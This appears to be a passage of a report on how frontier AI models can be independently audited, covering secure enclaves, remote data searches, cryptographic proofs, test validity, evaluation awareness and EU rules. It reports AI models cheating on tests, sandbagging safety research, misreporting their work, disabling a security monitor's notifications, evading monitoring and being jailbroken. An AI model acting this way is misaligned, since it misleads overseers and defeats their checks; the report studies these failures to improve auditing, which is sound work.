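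Google's software also contained proprietary parts that the check on hidden code could not cover. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted a setup in which nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

Attestation can prove that a genuine chip is running software with a particular fingerprint, but somebody still has to find out what that software does. Ideally, an outsider would read the source code, build the program from it and get the same fingerprint. That was impossible for part of the system, because each build of Google's operating system for the enclave uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

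An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the company being audited, and it helped verify its own equipment. The setup protects well against an accidental leak of the questions and less well against a deliberate one, though even then it is much better than sending Google the questions in readable form.

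Enclave systems can also have ordinary security faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of a system that WhatsApp built on such hardware. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe. For example, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the system's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

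Finding such faults takes a lot of work. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google cloud system that also uses attestation, ten consultants spent a combined 100 working days on it. An evaluator with a small staff could not repeat that before every test and would have to rely on someone else's review.

Trask and colleagues estimate that running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead, and they consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. In March 2026, the US agency NIST announced joint research with OpenMined on confidential testing (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

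### A better black-box test is still a black-box test

AVERI sent the model questions and read its answers. Because Google could not have prepared for those questions, the answers are better evidence than those from an ordinary test. But AVERI learned nothing about the model's internal calculations, so this method would hardly help an auditor searching for a backdoor.

In principle, the evaluator's code could also record activations or compute gradients inside an enclave and send out only a summary. The company would then have to decide how much information to let out, because activations might help someone reconstruct the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even output probabilities have allowed researchers to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers.

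White-box research is also hard to plan in advance, because researchers decide what to calculate next after seeing each result. Under this procedure, both sides would have to approve every new program. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in 2024, fifty small experiments would need about 23 hours of joint meetings. Approving a flexible set of tools once would save time, but the company would then know less about how the evaluator would use them.

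The test also doesn't show whether customers use the same model that went into the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes using similar hardware to let users verify that they are talking to a compliant model. The company would presumably have to serve its customers from such hardware too, which is a much larger commitment than a single test.

### Searching a dataset without seeing it

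PySyft also works for training data. In the simplest arrangement, the data stay on the company's server and the evaluator sends a program to run on them. Dailymotion, a French video platform, used this setup in 2023 to let researchers examine its recommendations. Without seeing the underlying data, the researchers found that its algorithm did not give highly suggestive videos disproportionate exposure.

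EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried the same approach with OpenMined on a language model's training data. The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. Most came from public collections of web text and example conversations, but the UK AISI supplied a private set with a lot of material on three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

The evaluator first received mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but invented contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI for review. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data, inspected the results and released a summary, without ever giving the evaluator the documents.

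The program used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score for a word if the word appears often in that document and rarely in the others. EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure how well the search had worked:

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
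|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search for influenza missed more than four in ten relevant documents, and about four in five of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. EleutherAI wanted to know only whether the material was present, and the search gave the correct answer. A better method, such as searching by meaning, might have found more. But an auditor of a real dataset would not know how many documents the search had missed, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure their method's performance on other data first.

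Remote analysis leaves the company with a lot of control. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's trials up to early 2025, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could make companies cooperate with important research they would rather decline. In EleutherAI's trial, the owner also reviewed the results before releasing them. That is sensible when the documents contain personal data, but it also puts the company in charge of releasing results that could embarrass it.

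### Reading the data on the company's premises

An auditor can also visit the company and read the data there under supervision. METR's reviewers did this with the agents' transcripts after the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo access to relevant training data. If the auditor notices something unexpected in a document, she can change her search within minutes. This method requires no special cryptography, but the auditor will remember what she reads.

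Courts have ordered inspections of this kind in copyright cases. In 2024, a federal court in California approved rules that let representatives of authors suing OpenAI inspect its training data. The representatives had to work on a secured computer without an internet connection and could take notes but not copy the data.

In The New York Times's separate case against OpenAI, experts searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased saved search results on one of those machines. The lawyers did not claim that this was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account. Either way, inspectors who work on a company's machines need a safe way to keep their own records.

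Unlike a voluntary auditor, a court can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. But the claimants' experts are looking for the claimants' works. If they came across instructions for making a pathogen, they would have no reason to report it, and the court's confidentiality rules might prevent them from doing so.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can provide guarantees without special hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that prevents the company from switching weights later. When the model answers a question, the company produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer. An outsider can check the proof without the weights. A proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

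If a company proved that its test answers and a sample of its answers to customers came from the same model, it could no longer pass the test with one model and sell another. Until recently, producing such proofs was far too slow for large models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights.

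*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token. On a single GPU, it proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the 4,096-token proof cost only about 6.4 cents. It was 134.8 MiB in size, and one processor core could check it in 19 seconds.

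Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It worked on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 MB, but with the default settings, a proof checks only one token of the answer.

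The model also has to run on whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds results differently depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Because the two models differ slightly, the proof would apply to what customers use only if the company sold the whole-number version.

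A proof of a model's test score does not keep the auditor's questions secret from the company. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by having the company commit to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions. The company then proves the resulting score. It can't adjust the tested model to the questions, though it could train its next model on them. The researchers estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but they measured only the main operations.

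Proving how a company trained its model is much harder. Liang and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitively expensive" for language models. They cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and each step of training a frontier model requires far more computation.

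### Did the company leave the dangerous papers out?

Suppose a company claims that it removed all papers on making a certain family of viruses more contagious before it trained its model. An auditor has to confirm this.

A double-blind test can show whether the model answers expert questions about these viruses. Failure on every question is reassuring, though the model may be refusing to answer or concealing its abilities. Correct answers don't prove that the training data covered these viruses, because the model may have worked them out from ordinary biology. The test therefore can't settle what was in the training data, but it helps auditors judge the danger, which may matter more than the company's claim.

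A remote search tests the claim directly. Suppose the search has a 57% chance of finding any given paper, as in EleutherAI's search for influenza, and it finds nothing. If one paper had slipped through the filter, the search would have had a 43% chance of missing it. The chance of missing every paper falls to about 8% with three papers (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43) and about 0.02% with ten. The search is therefore likely to expose a filter that failed badly, but it can easily miss a single leftover paper.

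This calculation assumes that each paper has an independent chance of being found. In practice, a search may consistently miss the same type of document, such as papers that use an unusual name for the virus. The missed documents matter because, as EleutherAI warns, a large model may learn effectively from only a few loosely related documents.

**An on-site inspection** lets the auditor look for such blind spots. She can read the company's filtering code, look through the papers it removed and search for similar ones it kept. Reading documents at random is of limited use. If she reads 3,000 and finds no dangerous paper, she can be 95% confident that such papers make up less than about one in 1,000 of the dataset. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly a million of them.

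A cryptographic proof could show how well the committed model predicts the text of a particular paper. Unusually good predictions suggest that the model memorised the paper, although other documents may also have quoted it. The company may still have trained on a paper that the model predicts poorly, since models do not memorise everything in their training data. The auditor would also have to choose the papers in advance and show them to the company.

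The best plan is probably to search the data remotely or on site, inspect the filter, and use the double-blind test to find out whether any remaining gap matters.

### Is it the data that the company trained on?

Even a perfect search only covers the dataset that the company presents. A dishonest company could delete the papers from a copy and show the auditor the copy. An honest one could omit data by mistake, for example if an early stage of training used an older collection that nobody remembered to include. EleutherAI says the evaluator needs to know that the program ran on the promised data, and lists this as an unsolved problem.

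If the company gives the auditor a hash of every data file before training starts, it cannot change the files later without being caught. But the hashes do not show that the training run used those files, or that it used no others. The company's model might also learn the dangerous material from text written by another model that had read the papers, even if no file contained the papers themselves.

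To close the gap, someone has to show that the finished weights came from the data. A cryptographic proof of training would do this, but it takes far too much computation. The auditor could instead repeat the training and compare the results, which would require the company's data, its code and an enormous amount of computing power. Repeating only a short stretch between two checkpoints would take much less. But the weights might not match exactly because of the rounding differences that Solberg describes, so the auditor would have to decide how close a match to accept.

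The company could also train the model inside enclaves that sign a record of the data they read. This would require a great deal of new engineering, because the double-blind test used one chip, while training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips over weeks or months.

For now, an auditor has to rely on ordinary evidence, such as computer logs, storage records and interviews with engineers. If the logs show that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, not counting repeats, but the dataset shown to the auditor contains only 14 trillion, the company has to explain where the other trillion came from.

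## With full access, could today's tests support a certificate?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, record its activations, retrain it and test it for as long as they can pay for the computers, without a contract or the developer's approval. Yet open-weight models have no accepted certificate of general safety either. This suggests that closed weights are not the main obstacle, and that measuring safety would remain a problem even with full access. A certifier needs a standard, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

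Buyers can get comparative scores instead. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 benchmarks run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These scores can help a company choose between the two models, but they don't establish whether 2.3% is low enough for software that can pay invoices.

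The open-weight comparison is imperfect. Many developers publish the weights but keep the training data secret. Perhaps nobody has wanted to pay for certification, and few binding rules set requirements for models. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, and a certificate for the original would not cover the altered copies.

Auditors struggle even when they have the weights and know there is something to find. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing game, which used open-weight models, the AI auditor missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs with its best tool.

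### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

A test of whether a model could help make biological weapons might consist of several hundred questions about pathogens. A high score could mean that the model would be useful to a weapon-maker, or only that it knows a lot of microbiology. Researchers call this the problem of construct validity. The Frontier Model Forum gives this example and a similar one from computer security, where "capture the flag" exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. Even with access to the weights, someone still has to establish how the test relates to the harm.

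Tests also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that companies used for years to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models had often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

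A faulty check makes a model look weaker than it is, while other faults make it look stronger, such as leaving the answer in a hidden file or in the code's saved history. OpenAI considers broken problems common enough that evaluators should routinely look for them.

Reading a model's work does not always reveal what happened. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tests designed to tempt models into cheating. The automatic graders flagged some of its solutions, but peralice at first blamed the graders because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the code differed from those the model claimed to have used, and that the difference mattered.

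### One model, three time horizons

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and estimating the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

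GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

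| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

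If a standard allowed certification only for models with a horizon below 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two. Even under the first rule, it would pass only narrowly if the true value were at the top of the interval. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards values as high as 270 hours as far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

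A standard could require everyone to count cheating as failure. Laboratories would then get more consistent results, but a model that cheated more would have a shorter horizon and look less capable. If the limit was meant to keep out dangerously capable models, cheating would help a model pass.

The choice of rule had also affected an earlier estimate. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating.

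METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a certifier would need a result that another laboratory could reproduce.

### Failing to find an ability

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still succeed under other conditions. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on an ability, and the auditor cannot easily tell how much higher the true level may be.

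Computing power is one reason. When the UK AISI tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget it tried. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, also matters. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score as a lower bound if it was still improving when they stopped.

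An attacker may also have more money than the auditor, or better tools a year later. A statement that a model failed under a certain budget can remain true while the danger grows.

A model may also underperform of its own accord. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model met about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and about 16% for the others, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the real sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it.

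Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, wrote that they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the reason, an auditor measuring the model's ability with only the safety version would have missed more than a third of the performance seen in the other version.

With full access, an auditor can fine-tune the model before testing it. The result is still a lower bound on the model's capabilities, but probably a much better one. It can be good enough to support a certificate when the model is far from having the dangerous capability. If a model fails the easiest steps of a task after fine-tuning and with a generous budget, it is unlikely to manage the whole task.

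The most capable models no longer offer that margin in every field. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A certificate for such a model would have to rest on evidence that the safeguards hold and that the model behaves well, which is harder to obtain than evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

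### When the model recognises the test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting in a test roughly as it would in use. This is a weaker assumption if the model can distinguish testing from use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

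The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

These figures show what models can do when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. The measurement also has validity problems. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real work. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did worse in the test, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage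 points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Their reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. The models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it.

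Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Saying only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating a purpose for the evaluation changed the results greatly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. They matched the tests to real work only approximately and used a small sample of six models.

peralice got a different result with Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment that tempted the model to take a shortcut, a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

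These findings make it hard to correct a score for a model's awareness of being tested, because the effect seems to vary in size and direction with the model, the test and what the model infers the test is for. If awareness raised every model's score by ten points, an auditor could subtract ten points.

Companies could help by measuring how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour and publishing the results. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of awareness connected to the model's choices in 43% of its test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic got these figures with tools that read the model's internals. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell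 whether to trust the other results more or less.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to an Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence may likewise decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

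White-box access may reduce the problem. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model, but an auditor of a commercial model would not have that knowledge.

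Another approach is to draw on real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When the task involves tools, a second model has to invent the tools' replies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal that the situation is simulated. A purely observational study avoids this problem, but researchers have to wait for a failure to happen. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real use does not let people anticipate new problems.

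Tests can still be useful when models know they are being tested. According to OpenAI, the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study that did better in the test also tended to do better in real work. The test could therefore help someone choose the better of two models. But a certificate has to state that a model is good enough, which a ranking alone can't establish.

### Results that expire

A sound result can become out of date even if the weights don't change. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The company can alter what the product does by giving the model a new tool, relaxing a filter, rewriting its standing instructions or sending some customers' questions to a different model.

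An incident at OpenAI shows why the tools available in a test matter. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include a security monitor's notifications and disabled them. A test that didn't give the same model access to those notifications could not have revealed this mistake.

New models also behave in new ways. thezvi reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the weakness on safety research that appeared in GPT-6 Astra. Tests also become outdated, because newer models may detect that an environment is artificial when earlier models did not. OpenAI concludes that evidence that was enough to justify confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

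Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They suggest reviewing slowly changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing models after major changes, and monitoring fast-changing settings continuously. This would keep a certificate accurate, but a buyer who needs it to cover a year's contract might have little use for one that lapsed at every update.

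### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose these problems are solved, so that the test measures the right thing, the model cannot recognise the test, and nothing changes afterwards. If an auditor runs *n* trials and sees no failures, how safe is the model?

Let *p* be the true chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time, so the auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

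| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

So after 3,000 clean trials, the auditor cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. Whether 10,000 would be acceptable depends on the failure. That many might be tolerable if the failure is misreporting the result of a calculation, but disastrous if it is giving working instructions for a weapon.

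Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. If a person spent one minute checking each trial, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years for one full-time employee. Software can check much faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles.

The formula also helps interpret companies' claims. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". That is a large improvement however many cases there were, but 0% means little as an estimate of Astra's failure rate without the number of cases. A model with no failures in 100 cases could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, and one with no failures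 in 1,000 cases could have a rate of up to 0.3%.

Common faults are much easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, Transluce, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. For a fault that occurs in 2% of sessions, 150 independent sessions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A moderately sized audit can therefore show that a model is bad at something much more easily than it can show that it is safe.

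### Attackers do not pick their questions at random

The 3/*n* rule works if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Neither condition is realistic for a frontier model.

Attackers look for inputs that a safeguard fails to block. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000. An auditor who runs 3,000 trials has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who makes 3,000 different attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse the method or post it online. The filter's failure rate may be close to 100% against people who know the method.

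The UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious computer-security questions OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. An average over ordinary questions would not have revealed this weakness. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

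Trials can also be too similar. An auditor might write 30 scenarios and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and wording. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 30, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 10%.

After the test, customers also find new purposes for a model and connect it to new software, so the auditor's sample may no longer resemble how the model is used. Customers may all be using the same weights, too. Unlike a loose wire in one coffee maker, a web page that causes an error in one copy of the model can cause errors in thousands of others on the same day.

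Engineers understand how insulation fails, so electrical laboratories can learn a lot about how it will hold up in ordinary use from a few severe tests on a handful of samples. An auditor with a comparable theory of why a language model behaves well could draw firm conclusions from a few thousand trials, but nobody has such a theory.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit of this kind can offer certainty, but Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels don't rate the model itself, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

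| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might claim | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
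| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, some training data, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, all training data, authority to examine anything | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
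| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

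At the start of 2026, they considered Level 1 achievable and expected Level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. In its four-month assessment at OpenAI, Apollo has much of the access they describe for Level 2, but OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may interview.

Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. At Level 3, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They would need reliable records of how each model was trained, software that detects changes in behaviour, and a thorough study of the models' internals. Cryptographic proof of a full training run remains far too expensive. Level 3 also calls for several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, and a body that can inspect their work.

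Level 4 assumes the company is determined to cheat and has the resources of a state. Its methods come partly from arms control. Auditors would use chips that can prove what they have run, and would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. They would make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they labelled both dates uncertain.

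Most of these measures are meant to stop the company from deceiving the auditor, and they would do less about the limits of the tests. The researchers list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at Level 3. An auditor could be certain of having seen every model, document and training run and still not know how a model will respond to a question nobody has asked it.

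### Certifying something narrower

Supporters of audits can reply that a frontier AI audit could examine narrow questions with checkable answers, and that nobody needs to certify a model as safe in general. An accountant, similarly, does not certify that a company is a good investment.

A company might claim that no employee can copy its model weights without a second person's approval. To check this, an auditor can read the access rules, inspect the logs, interview the people who run the system and try to copy a dummy file without that approval. AI companies already hold certificates for parts of their information security. An auditor can check governance in a similar way, by finding out whether the people responsible for a release saw the test results before they approved it and whether anyone overruled an objection.

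These questions avoid several of the difficulties described above. They concern rules and events rather than every possible input to a model. The answers don't depend on whether a model can tell that it is being tested, although employees might know that they are under examination. Management procedures also tend to change more slowly than models.

Reviewers can also check a company's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists common mistakes in arguments that a model is safe, such as treating a lack of evidence of a risk as evidence that the risk is absent, or assuming without good reason that attackers lack skill. A reviewer can point out such mistakes without running the model.

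Specific claims can still be hard to verify. Apollo will assess several at OpenAI, which thezvi lists. One is that training did not encourage models to work against the developers. Training records would disprove this if they showed rewards for such behaviour. An auditor can search the company's logs for attempts by models, but the value of finding none would again depend on how many the monitors miss. The claim that a model's reasoning would reveal such behaviour is partly a prediction about cases that have not happened.

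Narrow audits can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit correctly assesses what it examined but misjudges the company's overall risk. For example, the public product may be well protected while the servers used for training are not. A company may follow its release procedure perfectly even though the procedure is too weak. Records may describe what the company intended to do rather than what its staff did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

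Today's methods could support a statement with clear limits. Auditors could state, for example, that they tested a named version with certain tools and filters, within a stated budget, and found no failures in 30,000 trials of a particular kind. They might add that the company followed its release procedure, and that the finding lapses if the company changes any of the listed components. A bank or hospital with expert staff could make good use of this statement, but a customer who saw only a mark on a website might think the model was safe without knowing the limits of the audit.

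## What rules would an auditor check a company against?

When an auditor checks whether a company followed its release procedure, that procedure is the criterion. For frontier models, the company nearly always writes it. A law can set the criteria instead, but it can also require audits without specifying what auditors should check.

A law on audits has to supply a duty to be inspected, a standard to check against, and a right of access, as restaurant inspections show. If a city didn't require every restaurant to have a yearly inspection, only clean restaurants would invite an inspector. If it set no standard, such as a maximum temperature for refrigerators, the inspector could only check whether the cooks obey the owner's own rules. If it gave her no right to enter the kitchen, she could inspect only the dining room.

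None of the European and American rules described below gave a frontier model's auditor all three in December 2026.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed standard, but that standard applies mainly to particular uses of AI. The Act classes software as high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan, or works as a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

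That sounds like a compulsory audit, but for most of the listed uses the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration. Outsiders have a role in two situations:

- A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside certifier that a national authority has approved.
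- AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that examines a biometric system can see the training and test data. If every other reasonable way to check the system has failed, it can also ask for the trained model and its parameters. This right of access is unusually strong, but it doesn't extend to the general-purpose models that worry governments most.

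The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and someone has to turn that into a test. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Once a standard is official, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act.

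The EU postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. An amending law came into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2026, neither the standards nor the duties were in place.

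### The EU's Code of Practice

General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Companies must instead test the most capable ones, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but the Act does not require an outsider to do the testing.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

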